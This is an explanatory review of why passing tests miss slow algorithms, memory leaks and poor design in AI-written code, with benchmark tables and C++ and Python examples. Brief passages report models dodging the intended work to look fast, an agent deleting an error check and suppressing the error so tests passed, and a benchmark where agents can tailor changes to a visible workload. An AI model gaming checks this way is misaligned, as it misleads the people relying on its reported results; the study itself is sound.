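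| Model | Pass rate | Chance of writing the faster program | Speed rank by language |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.7% | 62% | Between 1st and 5th |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 99.0% | 58% | Between 1st and 6th |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 95.8% | 51% | 2nd in C++, 10th in Python |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 88.5% | 47% | 4th in C++, 12th in PHP |
| Grok 4.6 | 98.4% | 39% | Between 11th and 13th |

Grok 4.6 solved far more problems than GPT-5.4-mini, but its correct programs were usually slower. The largest gap in running time on the LeetCode problems was between Grok 4.6 and GPT-6 Astra, with Grok's programs taking 1.6 times as long. The largest gap on the problems with heavy computation was 3.6 times. Across all 13 models, pass rate correlated somewhat with speed on LeetCode (0.59), but the correlation was not statistically significant after a correction for multiple tests. With so few models, a moderate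 relationship remains possible.

Between any two languages, an average of 75% of model pairs keep the same order. The researchers' simulation suggests the figure would be about 86% if language made no difference. Claude Opus 5.5 ranked first in Python and PHP, and GPT-6 Astra ranked first in the other five languages. The rank changes overstate the effect of language because many models in the middle are nearly equal. With all languages combined, 36 of the 78 model pairs did not differ significantly in speed. GPT-6 Astra was also first, or statistically tied for first, in every language.

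A very fast program may have avoided the intended work. One of Claude Opus 5.5's Python programs ran 64 times faster than the next fastest because it compiled and called C code. Four other programs calculated their answers with a formula instead of building the data structures that the problem was meant to test. Rua and colleagues excluded all five programs from the speed rankings, though the programs still counted as correct.

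In both DSEffi-Bench's main comparison and PerfArena, the models wrote each program in one attempt, without running it. A coding agent can time its program and make it faster, so it may write faster code than these results suggest. But it can only notice a slow algorithm if it tries a large enough input, and the examples in a task description are usually small.

### When the slower program is good enough

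On many tasks, inefficiency has no practical consequences. As Liu and colleagues point out, all complexities are effectively equal when the input is tiny. Rua and colleagues started with 1,973 LeetCode problems and kept 886 after removing those that the site could not time reliably, those whose solutions ran too fast to measure, and those on which fast and slow solutions barely differed. However, some of the removed problems may have met these criteria because LeetCode's tests are too small.

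The slower program is often simpler too. Re-sorting the scoreboard takes one line and always leaves the teams in the right order. With the ordered structure, the program has to remove a team before changing its result. If a developer later swaps those two steps, a search of the tree may go to the wrong place and fail to find the team, so it isn't removed. For a contest with 100 teams, the ordered structure saves less than a millisecond, which is too little to justify this risk.

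The simpler program is the better choice if its input has a known upper limit, it meets the time requirement at that limit, and it runs too rarely for the extra time to add up. A report that takes 1.3 seconds instead of a fraction of a millisecond is fine once a day. A web server that does the same calculation for 100 visitors a second would need 130 seconds of computing time every second. The limit also has to hold against hostile users, who can overload a server by sending it the largest input it accepts.

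A program is still at fault if it exceeds a limit in its specification, as the re-sorting program did in ProjDevBench. But if a program passes and nobody has stated how large its input can become, we can't tell from the verdict whether its algorithm is good enough. A shop's software may work well with 1,000 customers and become unusable with 100,000, even though it still passes all its original tests.

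## Why do tests miss memory and other resource failures?

A functional test compares a program's output with the expected output, so a program can pass even if it mishandles memory, files or connections. When the program ends, the operating system takes back the program's memory and closes its files, so a short test often shows no sign of the fault.

### Four kinds of failure

A memory leak can take days to cause a failure. Suppose a web service leaks 1 kilobyte per request. A test with 100 requests leaks 100 kilobytes, which nobody would notice. At a million requests a day, the service leaks about 1 gigabyte a day and uses up a server's 16 gigabytes of memory in about two weeks.

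A program that leaks open files or connections usually fails sooner. Linux often allows a process only 1,024 open files by default. A service that leaves one file open per request would fail after about a thousand requests but pass a test that sends twenty.

A program makes an invalid memory access when it reads or writes outside the memory that holds its data, for example by reading the eleventh element of a ten-element array. C++ usually doesn't check for this. The program may crash, or it may read a leftover value that happens not to affect the output.

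A program can also exceed a memory limit without leaking anything, by holding too much data at once. As with slow algorithms, small test inputs hide the problem.

### A leak on an error path

Many leaks occur only when something goes wrong, and tests that supply valid input never reach that code. In ProjDevBench's BASIC interpreter project, Lu and colleagues traced 25 leaking submissions to a number conversion that failed after the program had reserved memory for two expressions. The following C++ code is a simplified illustration. It handles a BASIC line such as `IF A > B THEN 100`, which jumps to line 100 if the condition is true:

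```cpp
Expression* lhs = parse(leftText);
Expression* rhs = parse(rightText);
int target = std::stoi(lineText);   // text to number
if (greater(lhs, rhs)) jumpTo(target);
delete lhs;
delete rhs;
```

If the user types `THEN TEN` instead, the following happens:

1. `parse` reserves memory for the expressions `A` and `B`.
2. `std::stoi` can't convert "TEN" to a number, so it throws an exception, which signals an error.
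3. The program leaves this code immediately to look for an error handler, and skips both `delete` lines.
4. The handler prints an error message, and the interpreter waits for the next line. The two expressions stay in memory, although no variable refers to them any more.

The error message is correct, so a test that only compared output would pass. The judge rejected the submissions because it also checked for leaks.

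Lu and colleagues found that the agents handled errors they had explicitly planned for, but not exceptions thrown by ordinary operations. A programmer could add `delete` lines to every possible exit, but would easily miss one. The usual C++ solution is to give each expression an owner that releases it automatically:

```cpp
std::unique_ptr<Expression> lhs(parse(leftText));
std::unique_ptr<Expression> rhs(parse(rightText));
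int target = std::stoi(lineText);
if (greater(*lhs, *rhs)) jumpTo(target);
```

Here `lhs` and `rhs` are objects with a destructor, a function that C++ runs when the program leaves the block containing the object. The destructor also runs if an exception ends the block early, provided a handler catches the exception. It frees the expression, so the code needs no `delete`. Programmers call this technique RAII ("resource acquisition is initialization") and also use it to close files and connections.

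The 25 submissions may include repeated attempts by the same agent, so they don't show how many agents made the mistake.

### What garbage collection does not prevent

Python, Java and JavaScript have a garbage collector, which frees memory that the program can no longer reach. The two expressions would therefore not leak in these languages. However, a garbage collector does not delete temporary files, and it keeps any data the program still refers to, even if the program will never use it again.

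*Software Aging in LLM-Generated Applications* (Santos, Vitagliano et al., 2026) describes both problems in AI-written web services. A JavaScript service that turns images into an animated GIF deletes its temporary files only after sending the result. If the conversion fails, the program jumps to the error handler and leaves the files on the disk, much as the BASIC interpreter leaves its expressions in memory.

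A Python service for storing credit card numbers keeps every entry in memory, with no limit and no way to remove old ones. The Rust version does the same, although Rust releases memory automatically without a garbage collector. The service has to keep the card numbers, so the problem is more a poor choice of where to store them than a forgotten clean-up.

### Invalid memory access

In a ProjDevBench project about managing a graphics processor's memory, 21 submissions crashed because they used invalid pointers to matrices. Lu and colleagues note that the programs crashed despite containing assertions, which stop a program if a stated condition is false. An assertion detects only the errors its programmer thought to check for. For example, a check that a pointer is not empty still succeeds after the program has freed the matrix it points to.

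These crashes at least produced a "runtime error" verdict. To find invalid memory accesses that do not cause a crash, programmers use sanitizers, which add checks to a program when it is compiled and report violations as it runs. In *The Illusion of Safety*, Mahmud, Sikder and colleagues (2026) applied two sanitizers to C++ solutions for 851 programming-contest tasks. Three open-weight models (Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B) wrote 7,223 of the solutions, and people wrote 1,695.

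| Programs | AI programs with a violation | Human programs with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| All that compiled | 9.3% | 2.6% |
| Those that ran at least one test | 15.5% | 4.3% |
| Those that passed every test | 1.8% (14 of 764) | 3.6% (27 of 748) |

The tests rejected most, but not all, of the AI programs with violations. Only 19% of the AI programs passed every test, compared with 75% of the human ones, so the AI programs that passed may mostly solve easier tasks. The lower AI figure in the last row therefore doesn't show that AI-written code is safer once it passes.

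Many of the violations are also not resource failures. The most common type in AI programs was integer overflow, where a number becomes too large for its variable. Among compiled programs, 2.39% of the AI ones and 0.24% of the human ones accessed memory outside a reserved block. All three models are much weaker than current ones, and they wrote each program without a chance to test and revise it.

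### A memory limit that requires a different design

ProjDevBench's file-storage project limits memory to 6 mebibytes. Lu and colleagues describe a program that used 8.2 mebibytes because the agent kept the data in a hash table in memory. They suggest using a B+ tree on disk instead.

A hash table in memory grows with the number of records. If each record takes 64 bytes, 6 mebibytes can hold at most about 98,000 of them, and fewer in practice because the rest of the program also needs memory. With a B+ tree, the program reads only a few blocks of the file to find a record, so it needs little memory however many records the file contains.

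This resource failure is therefore also a design failure. Releasing memory sooner wouldn't fix it, because the program still needs all the records. The agent has to move the data to disk and rewrite the code that stores and finds it. The verdict "memory limit exceeded" is the same for this problem as for a leak that one added line could fix.

The failure also depended on the memory limit. A similar ProjDevBench project allows 64 mebibytes, so a program that used 8.2 would have been well within its limit.

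### What each measurement misses

| Method | What it detects | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Memory limit | Use above a fixed maximum | Leaks and waste below the maximum |
| Leak detector | Memory that the program did not free and can no longer reach | Leaks in code the tests never run; useless data the program still refers to |
| Address sanitizer | Invalid memory accesses during a run | Faults in code the tests never run |
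| Static analysis | Suspicious code, without running it | Faults that match none of its rules; it also raises false alarms |
| Peak memory | The most memory in use at any one time | Slow growth during a short test |
| Long load test | Memory growth over hours or days | The cause of the growth; faults that the chosen requests do not trigger |

Even a very large number of tests can miss a leak. *Finding Memory Leaks in C/C++ Programs via Neuro-Symbolic Augmented Static Analysis* (Huang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes one in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. A function builds a data structure and fails to free it only when two particular conditions are both true. The researchers ran more than 9.8 billion automatically generated test cases over 24 hours, with a leak detector switched on, and did not trigger the leak.

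Static analysis can examine such a path without an input that reaches it, but standard tools often don't recognise a project's own functions for reserving and freeing memory. Huang and colleagues used a language model to identify these functions and passed the information to two existing analysers, CodeQL and Infer. In seven projects with 3.4 million lines of code, this method found 52 leaks, whereas CodeQL alone found 19 and Infer alone found 3. Because these are established open-source projects, the result shows the limits of the tools but doesn't measure how often agents cause leaks.

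Different tools also find different faults. Mahmud and colleagues compared the sanitizers with ESBMC, a program that searches mathematically for inputs that cause a violation. Of the programs that ran at least one test, the sanitizers flagged 657 and ESBMC flagged 1,280, but only 120 were in both groups. One reason is that ESBMC checks inputs that the task rules out, such as a negative number of items. It also checks only the first ten iterations of a loop, so it misses faults that appear later.

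### Why peak memory hardly separates current models

Peak memory is easier to measure consistently than running time. When Rua and colleagues repeated their LeetCode submissions, a program's highest memory reading was at most 1.07 times its lowest. For their own rankings, they recorded each program's peak physical memory use.

On the LeetCode problems, each of the 13 models had between a 49% and a 51% chance of using less memory than another model, so this measure did not separate them. On the ten problems with heavy computation, only 5 of the 78 pairs of models differed significantly, and GPT-6 Astra used less memory in all 5.

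The models may be about equal, but the measurement could also hide differences because it includes the memory used by the software that runs the language. Suppose this software uses 50 megabytes in C#, and one solution needs 1 megabyte for its data while another needs 4. The totals, 51 and 54 megabytes, differ by about 6%. Rua and colleagues treat differences of up to 9.8% in C# as ties, so these two solutions would tie even though one needs four times as much memory for its data.

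*EvoCodeBench* (2026) compares models' programs with human submissions. GPT-5.2's Python programs scored 68.06 on running time but only 37.98 on memory, which suggests that the model often favoured speed over memory. The score reflects how many submissions a program beats, not by how much. If most submissions use nearly the same amount of memory, a tiny saving can raise the score considerably.

### Leaks and unclosed resources in AI-written code

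Researchers have less evidence on resource failures in AI-written code than on speed or design. Kadam's review of 628 studies includes memory use under efficiency but leaves out reliability, because researchers can rarely measure reliability on single functions or repositories. Much of the evidence also comes from models that wrote each program in one attempt, whereas a coding agent could run a leak detector and correct its work.

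Sabra, Schmitt and Tyler (2025), in *Assessing the Quality and Security of AI-Generated Code*, looked for unclosed resources in Java programs that five models wrote for 4,442 tasks. They used SonarQube, a static analyser made by their employer, Sonar. One of its rules flags files and connections that a program may leave open. They give the number of violations for three models:

| Model | Tests passed | Unclosed resources | Per million lines of code |
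|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 77.04% | 54 | 146 |
| GPT-4o | 69.67% | 25 | 119 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 61.47% | 50 | 254 |

Claude Sonnet 4 passed the most tests but also left the most resources unclosed, partly because it wrote the most code. Llama 3.2 90B left the most unclosed per line of code. Claude Sonnet 4's 54 cases are only about one for every 82 tasks, but some tasks didn't call for opening a file or connection, so the rate among programs that opened one could be much higher.

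Sonar's *New data on code quality* reports 195 resource leaks per million lines of code from a later model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. These counts are warnings from an analyser, not failures observed in running programs. Sonar also sells tools for finding such faults, so it has an interest in showing that they are common.

Santos and colleagues measured running programs instead. They had AI tools write four web services in each of three languages, using Bolt for JavaScript, ChatGPT for Python and Gemini for Rust. If a service failed its functional tests, they discarded it and generated a new one, so all twelve passed. They then sent requests to each service continuously for 48 hours and recorded the server's memory use. For comparison, they ran three similar human-written Python services from GitHub.

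The table shows how fast the server's memory use grew, in megabytes per hour. Each figure is the median of the slopes between all pairs of readings.

| Service | JavaScript (AI) | Python (AI) | Rust (AI) | Python (human) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card storage | 1.9 | 2.2 | 1.4 | – |
| Image converter | 4.4 | 3.7 | 0.4 | 8.2 |
| Process monitor | 1.3 | 2.3 | 1.6 | 3.3 |
| Availability checker | 1.7 | 2.8 | 2.1 | 5.0 |

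The growth was statistically significant for every service except the Rust image converter. At the highest AI rate, 4.4 megabytes per hour, memory use rises by about 0.07 megabytes in a one-minute test and about 210 megabytes in 48 hours. If growth continued at that rate, it would fill the server's 16 gigabytes in about five months.

These figures don't prove that the services leak, because some of the increase in memory may come from elsewhere. Santos and colleagues measured the memory of the whole server, including the operating system and its temporary copies of files. Memory also grew with all three process monitors, although the researchers found no clear cause of lasting growth in the monitors' code.

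The comparison also gives no reason to think that AI-written services are worse. Memory grew between 1.4 and 2.2 times as fast in the human-written services as in the AI-written Python versions. However, there were only three human-written services, and they did not have exactly the same features.

### Memory use without a clear test of success

A test for leaks has an obvious target, since a program should release everything it no longer needs, but it is harder to say how much memory a program should use in the first place. Liang, Shi and colleagues (2026) point out in *MOA* that memory optimisation has no direct test of success, because wasteful programs usually keep working.

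One example comes from OpenHarmony, an operating system with more than 100 million lines of C and C++ code. Its developers defined a table of constants in a header, a file whose contents the compiler copies into every source file that includes it. The finished software therefore contained more than 100 copies of the table. Each copy worked correctly, so no functional test would fail.

MOA uses AI agents to find such patterns in memory measurements, search the rest of the code for them and write patches. It found 10,067 instances of waste and produced 769 patches for seven of the system's services. Human maintainers accepted 92.5% of the patches, and the memory the services reserved while running fell by 42.2% on average.

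Liang and colleagues needed both memory measurements and maintainers' reviews to judge the patches. The measurements show that the services use less memory, and the reviews provide evidence that the changes are acceptable. A benchmark could automate the measurements, but its designers would still have to decide how large a memory reduction counts as a success and how much extra complexity it justifies.

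## How can poor system design be measured when the tests pass?

Tests check what a program does now, whereas poor design mostly causes trouble later, when someone has to change it. Researchers have tried two ways of measuring poor design. One is to look for signs of it in the code itself, such as very complex functions or duplicated lines. The other is to give an agent further changes to make and see whether the existing code makes them harder.

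### A search tool that has to grow

Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *SlopCodeBench*, give the example of a command-line tool that searches source code. The agent builds it in five steps, called checkpoints:

1. Search Python files for exact text or simple text patterns.
2. Add JavaScript and C++.
3. Find code by its structure, for example every call to `print`, whatever it prints.
4. Add rules that select parts of the code and fix them automatically.
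5. Add Go, Rust and Java.

At the first checkpoint, the tool only has to handle Python, so an agent might write this (both versions here are invented):

```python
for path in root.rglob("*.py"):
    search(path, rules)
```

Another agent might keep the languages in a table:

```python
LANGUAGES = {".py": "python"}

for path in root.rglob("*"):
    language = LANGUAGES.get(path.suffix)
    if language:
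        search(path, language, rules)
```

Both versions pass the same tests, and the first is shorter. At the second checkpoint, the agent with the table adds nine file extensions to it. The other agent has to rewrite its loop and pass the language to the rest of the program, because a rule can now apply to only some languages. The third checkpoint requires a separate parser for each language. If an agent has scattered its Python-specific code across the program, it has to find and change all of that code again when the fifth checkpoint adds three more languages.

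The shorter version would be better if the tool never had to support another language. Whether a design is good therefore depends partly on changes nobody has requested yet.

### How SlopCodeBench works

SlopCodeBench, first published in March 2026 and later revised, has 36 problems of this kind, each with three to eight checkpoints, for a total of 196. The agent starts with an empty folder and extends its own code at every later checkpoint. Each checkpoint is a new session, so the agent can learn about its earlier decisions only by reading the code. The specification describes the program's commands, inputs and outputs but not how to divide the code into functions or files. The agent can't see the tests because they could hint at a design.

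Orlanski and colleagues tested 15 models on the Python version of the benchmark and counted solved checkpoints in three ways:

| Measure | Tests that the program must pass | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | All tests, including those from earlier checkpoints | 14.8% |
| Isolated | All tests for the current checkpoint | 28.1% |
| Core | Only tests of behaviour that the specification states or shows | 67.3% |

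No agent solved every checkpoint of any problem. The strict measure can count one mistake many times. If an agent introduces a fault at the second checkpoint and never repairs it, every later checkpoint fails too.

Between the first and last checkpoints, the core rate fell from 64.6% to 35.5%, and the average cost of a checkpoint more than doubled. The agents' own code may have slowed them down, but the later checkpoints may also be harder. The newest models in the study are GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, so the solve rates don't describe the current generation of agents.

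### Erosion and verbosity

Orlanski and colleagues also calculate two measures directly from the code. Structural erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in functions that are already complex. It uses cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through a function, which is roughly one plus the number of decisions such as `if` conditions and loops. Each function has a complexity mass:

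mass = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code)

The square root makes length count for less than complexity, so a function that is four times as long has only twice the mass. Erosion is the mass of all functions with a complexity above 10, divided by the mass of all functions. Here is an invented program with three functions:

| Function | Complexity | Lines | Mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| `read_rules` | 3 | 9 | 3 × 3 = 9 |
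| `print_match` | 5 | 16 | 5 × 4 = 20 |
| `find_matches` | 12 | 36 | 12 × 6 = 72 |

Only `find_matches` has a complexity above 10, so the erosion is 72 ÷ 101, or 71%. If the agent split this function into two with complexities of 6 and 7, erosion would fall to 0%, although the program's decision logic would stay the same.

Verbosity is the share of lines that are duplicates or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code, such as a variable that the program uses only once. A line with both faults counts once. If a program of 1,000 lines has 200 duplicated lines and 150 wasteful ones, and 50 lines are in both groups, its verbosity is (200 + 150 − 50) ÷ 1,000, or 30%.

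Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' runs and verbosity in 75.5%. For comparison, the researchers measured 473 Python repositories by human developers:

| | Agents | Human repositories |
|---|---|---|
| Average erosion | 68% | 34% |
| Average verbosity | 44% | 19% |
| Share in which erosion rose over time | 77% | 53% |

By these measures, the agents' code was 2.0 times as eroded and 2.3 times as verbose. Only 18 of the 473 repositories were more verbose than the average agent program.

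However, the two groups contain different kinds of software. The agents wrote new programs in a few large steps, while the human repositories range from hobby projects to major frameworks with long histories. The researchers also based some of the 137 patterns on waste they had seen in agents' code, so the verbosity measure may miss waste that is more typical of human code.

### A function that grew from complexity 13 to 92

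One of the problems, forge, is a command-line tool for managing records such as blueprints and modules. In Claude Opus 4.7's solution, the function `main` reads the user's command and calls the code that carries it out. At the first checkpoint, `main` had 38 lines and a complexity of 13, and it used Python's standard library to read the command's options. Its complexity rose at every checkpoint, and by the eighth it had 240 lines and a complexity of 92.

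The agent had replaced the standard library with its own loop. Users can write an option as `--name value` or `--name=value`, and the loop handles the two forms separately, as in this simplified example:

```python
if arg == "--name":
    name = args[i + 1]
    i += 2
elif arg.startswith("--name="):
    name = arg.split("=", 1)[1]
    i += 1
```

The loop contains such a pair of branches for each of seven options. The function's mass rose 18-fold, from about 80 (13 × √38) to about 1,425 (92 × √240).

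These 14 branches can all work correctly, but if the program later had to refuse empty values, the agent would have to edit each one. If a single helper function handled all the options, the agent would only have to edit that function.

### Does erosion predict later failures?

If erosion measures poor design, agents should do worse at the next checkpoint when their code is more eroded. Orlanski and colleagues calculated how several measures of the code correlate with the pass rate and cost of the next checkpoint:

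| Measure of the current code | Correlation with next pass rate | Correlation with next cost |
|---|---|---|
| Erosion | −0.02 | 0.17 |
| Complexity of the most complex function | −0.12 | 0.36 |
| Lines of code | −0.21 | 0.50 |

Erosion was almost unrelated to the pass rate at the next checkpoint, and using other complexity thresholds made little difference. The number of lines of code predicted both failure and cost better. Even that relationship may not be causal, because programs are longest at the later checkpoints, which may be the hardest. A fairer test would give an agent the same task on two versions of the code.

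### Agents building on their own changes

*Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) measured how inherited code affects an agent's later changes. The study used 100 sequences of three changes from the histories of 50 Python projects. An agent made the second and third changes twice, once starting from the developers' earlier changes and once from its own. The agent, instructions and hidden tests were the same both times, so the inherited code was the only systematic difference. The study covered five coding systems, each run with GPT-5.6-Luna and with DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

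In the following table, a task counts as solved only if the new change works and all tests from the earlier changes pass:

| Condition of the agent's earlier code | Pairs of runs | Solved from developers' code | Solved from agent's code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails some earlier tests | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% |
| Passes all earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% |
| All | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% |

Overall, the agent's success rate was 14 percentage points lower when it started from its own code than when it started from the developers' code. Of the 1,996 pairs, it succeeded only from the developers' code in 346 and only from its own in 66, so the difference is (66 − 346) ÷ 1,996, or −14.0 percentage points.

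Part of this gap follows from the definition of "solved". To count as solving a task, an agent that inherits a failing test also has to repair the old fault, although nobody has asked it to and it can't see the test. If only the new task counts, the gap is 5.6 points. That gap is unlikely to be chance, because on the first task, where both runs started from identical code, the results differed by only 1.8 points, in the opposite direction.

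When the agent's code passed all the earlier tests, building on it had no measurable disadvantage. Pan and colleagues conclude that the disadvantage of building on agents' code comes mainly from faults the agents left in it, and much less from code that is hard to maintain.

The evidence for the second half of this conclusion is weaker. After the researchers removed tasks that the earlier changes had already solved, agents completed the new task 1.1 points less often when they started from their own code. The 95% confidence interval runs from −3.8 to +1.6, so a modest disadvantage is still possible.

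Poor design also had little time to build up in these tasks. An agent had made at most two earlier changes, and the developers' versions of these changes were typically 17 lines long, in projects of about 1,700 lines. In SlopCodeBench, by contrast, the agents write the whole program.

Code that passes its tests can still cause failures in later tasks. In one case, an agent had to make a scheduling library work with Python 3, which no longer has the function `xrange`. The project's developers defined `xrange` once for the whole file, while the agent replaced it only in the function that the task exercised. Both versions passed the tests for this change and the next one. By the third task, other code in the file also used `xrange`, and the agent's version failed 8 of 10 tests.

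Such cases were not typical. Among the tasks where the agent's code passed all earlier tests and had not already solved the new task, 36 succeeded only when work started from the developers' code, and 53 only when it started from the agent's.

### Agents rewriting human code

Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, published in June, found a disadvantage even when the agent's code had passed its tests. They started with tasks from four existing benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, and proceeded as follows:

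1. They deleted the contents of the functions involved in a task and had an agent write them again.
2. They kept the agent's version only if it passed every test that the original code had passed and did not already solve the task.
3. An agent then attempted the task twice, once on the human version and once on the agent's version.

The four models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, GLM 4.7 and MiniMax M2.5. In 12 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark, the agent solved fewer tasks on the agent's version. The largest drop was 13.1 percentage points, and the average over all tasks and models was about 5.5. The average drop was 8.2 points for refactoring tasks, which reorganise code without changing what it does, and 4.1 for bug fixes.

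The researchers then looked for the cause in the cases where only one version led to success. When the agent had changed how the code checks its input or handles errors, the odds that only the human version led to success were 1.83 times as high as when it had not. For example, the original might raise an error when a value is missing, while the agent's version silently continues with an empty value. If no existing test covers the missing value, both versions pass, but the next task may depend on that error. The complexity and length of the agent's rewritten functions, relative to the human ones, did not predict which version led to success.

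Several differences could explain why Pan and colleagues found no such disadvantage. In the June study, the agent had rewritten the functions that the next task concerned, whereas in the October study, 55 of the 200 later tasks had no functional connection to the earlier changes. The June study also used older models and left out rewrites that had already solved the next task, which removed some of the agents' best work.

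Neither study could predict from the structure of an agent's code when the next task would fail, although Pan and colleagues had only 36 such failures to analyse. The cause of failure is clearer in the October study, where most of the loss came from faults that nobody had repaired. Patel and colleagues could trace the failing test to changed input checks or error handling in only 20.6% of the cases they examined, and did not find the cause in 74.4%. Better tests could catch some of these faults without measuring design.

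### Longer projects

*SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied larger changes over longer periods. It grouped the histories of seven open-source projects into 98 milestones, which changed 570 lines each on average. Its score gives partial credit for new features that work and subtracts for existing features that the agent breaks. Agents scored over 80% when each milestone started from the developers' code, but the best score was 38.03% when agents built on their own work from one milestone to the next.

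The agents kept implementing new features at a nearly steady rate, but the features they broke accumulated. Like the October study, this result suggests that most of the loss comes from faults agents leave in the code.

A similar comparison shows how the scoring method can enlarge such a gap. *EVOCODE-BENCH* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026; a different benchmark from EvoCodeBench) used 26 tasks with 5 to 15 rounds of changing requirements. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 78.9% of the rounds when it started each one from a correct reference program. When it built on its own code, it scored 44.0%, counting the best of four attempts. But in this second test, an attempt ends at the first failure, and all later rounds also count as failures.

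Suppose building on its own code did the agent no harm, each task had nine rounds, and 21.1% of rounds failed at random places. If the same rounds failed in every attempt, the score would be about 37%. If every failure were pure chance, taking the best of four attempts would raise the score to about 74%. The actual score lies between these values, so the gap alone doesn't show that the agent's own code made later rounds harder.

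### Design faults in particular programs

Deng and colleagues also compared agents' patches with the developers' and described three design faults. In one, the agent put a check in the wrong part of the program. Dubbo, a Java framework that connects services, uses a chain of components to supply the values a function needs. Each component has one method that decides whether to accept a value and another that produces it. The agent had to make the last component skip a conversion step for data streams. The developers checked for streams in the method that produces the value, but the agent did so in the method that decides whether to accept it, so the component refused streams altogether and three existing tests failed.

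The tests did not catch the other two faults, both in the command-line shell Nushell:

- **An error check:** The shell had to report an error if `break` appeared outside a loop. The agent deleted the function for checking this and suppressed the error in every block of code. The tests passed only because another part of the compiler still happened to catch the mistake.
- **An error message:** The agent changed the "expected type" in an error from a structured value to plain text. The message works, but other code can no longer examine the type without interpreting the text.

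The researchers chose these cases as illustrations, so they don't show how common such faults are.

*Beyond Functional Correctness* (Kashif, Li and colleagues, April 2026) counts design problems in whole applications. One of the researchers guided Cursor through building ten projects feature by feature, without writing any code by hand. The projects averaged 16,965 lines and met 91% of their functional requirements in manual tests.

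The static analysers CodeScene and SonarQube then reported 1,305 and 3,193 problems respectively, or about 8 and 19 per thousand lines. CodeScene's most common categories were duplicated code (383 cases), overly complex methods (377) and overly long methods (171). In a vocabulary app, for example, the six methods that create easy, medium and hard quizzes contain about 150 duplicated lines and only 30 unique ones, so correcting one mistake can require the same edit in three places.

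The study has no human-written applications for comparison, so its counts can't show whether Cursor's designs are worse than a typical developer's. Also, many of SonarQube's warnings concern accessibility or web framework conventions, which have little to do with how the program divides its work.

### How far to trust static measures

SonarQube originally reported 4,805 problems in the ten projects. Kashif and colleagues removed 1,612 (33.5%) as false alarms because they contradicted the documentation of the technology in use. For example, one rule flagged underscores in class names, which WordPress recommends. The two analysers also rarely reported the same problem. Only 133 issues overlapped, although the researchers compared only issues that the tools report at a similar level of detail.

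Erosion also has weaknesses. Because of its threshold, a small edit that raises a function's complexity from 10 to 11 moves the function's entire mass into the eroded share. An agent given the formula could lower its erosion by cutting long functions into arbitrary pieces, which might make the program harder to follow. Human repositories with at least 10,000 stars on GitHub averaged 37% erosion, compared with 33% for hobby projects, although one might expect well-established projects to have less erosion if it reflected poor design.

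Concentrated complexity may even have advantages. In *Conserved amount, negotiable placement. Prompting perturbs one architecture, an AI reviewer both*, Sagenschneider (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 make sixty successive changes to a veterinary clinic program. In the version built with the Spring framework, the agent added each new business rule to an existing method. In the OfficeFloor version, it added each rule as a separate function and connected it to the others. The finished programs had about the same total complexity, but measures of comprehension, cost and time were all better for the codebase with more concentrated complexity.

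The result comes from one program and one model, and Sagenschneider works for OfficeFloor. Still, it is evidence against treating concentrated complexity as a fault in itself. Code in one long function can be easier to follow than the same code in sixty small ones, because the reader sees all the steps in order, but separate functions are easier to test and replace. Sagenschneider argues that neither arrangement is the correct one and that choosing between them is a design decision.

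Human judgement is an imperfect standard too, since METR's maintainers rejected many human patches that their own projects had already merged. Averaging several reviewers' ratings would reduce the effect of personal taste, but reviewers can also disagree because they expect different future changes. A reviewer who expects the search tool to support more languages will prefer the table, which others may find needlessly complicated.

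Static measures are most useful for finding code to review. Tools can easily detect duplicated lines or a function with a complexity of 92, and a reviewer can then judge whether they will cause trouble. To measure how much harder a poor design makes later work, a benchmark has to include later changes and have the same agent make them twice, starting once from the agent-written code and once from a reference program, with the same tests.

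### When agents maintain the code

Many rules of good design exist because people find long or tangled code hard to understand. If agents make all future changes, code that people find tedious to read may do little harm as long as agents can work with it. The October study gives some support to this view. On the 325 tasks that agents solved from both versions, they typically used only about 3% more tokens when building on their own code.

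But some design faults make work harder for agents too. If a program has three copies of a method, an agent has to make the same correction in each, just as a person would, and may miss one. Agents also often start a task with no memory of earlier sessions, so they have to work out from the code where a rule belongs and which parts rely on it. In SlopCodeBench, where only agents worked on the programs, longer programs were associated with higher costs at the next checkpoint.

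Readability still matters wherever a person has to approve a change, explain a failure or take over when the agent gets stuck. Neither the June nor the October study tested how much harder agents' code makes this work, because agents made all the later changes in both. Patel and colleagues considered having human developers build on agents' code but decided that recruiting enough of them was not feasible. The developers' familiarity with each project would also have been difficult to control.

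## Do agents do better when asked for speed or clean design?

A coding agent may write a slow or badly organised program because it can't write a better one, or because the program worked and nobody had asked for more. Either could explain why agents re-sorted the contest scoreboard after every reveal. If an agent replaces the sorting once a developer asks for a program that handles 10,000 teams in a tenth of a second, the slow version was only its default, and a sentence in the instructions fixes the problem. If the agent still can't do it, the developer may need a stronger model or a human programmer.

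Success after a clear request proves that an agent has the ability, but an agent that fails may have it too, because it may have given up early or had no way to tell whether its changes helped. Agents can check improvements in speed more easily than improvements in design, because they can time a program before and after each change, and design has no measurement that simple.

### Speeding up real projects

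Two benchmarks, GSO and SWE-fficiency, test whether agents can make real software faster without breaking it. Each task comes from a change that a human expert made to speed up an open-source project. The agent receives the project as it stood before the change and a script that runs an example workload. It then has to make that workload run faster. GSO has 102 tasks from ten projects, and SWE-fficiency has 498 from nine.

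The expert's change is the target. *PerfAgent* (2026), which describes an agent designed for such tasks, divides the agent's speedup by the expert's. Suppose a workload takes 60 seconds originally, 20 seconds after the expert's change and 24 seconds after the agent's. The ratio is 2.5 ÷ 3, or 0.83, so the agent has not matched the expert, although it more than halved the running time. GSO also runs hidden tests, but on SWE-fficiency, which has none, an agent can tailor its change to the workload it has seen.

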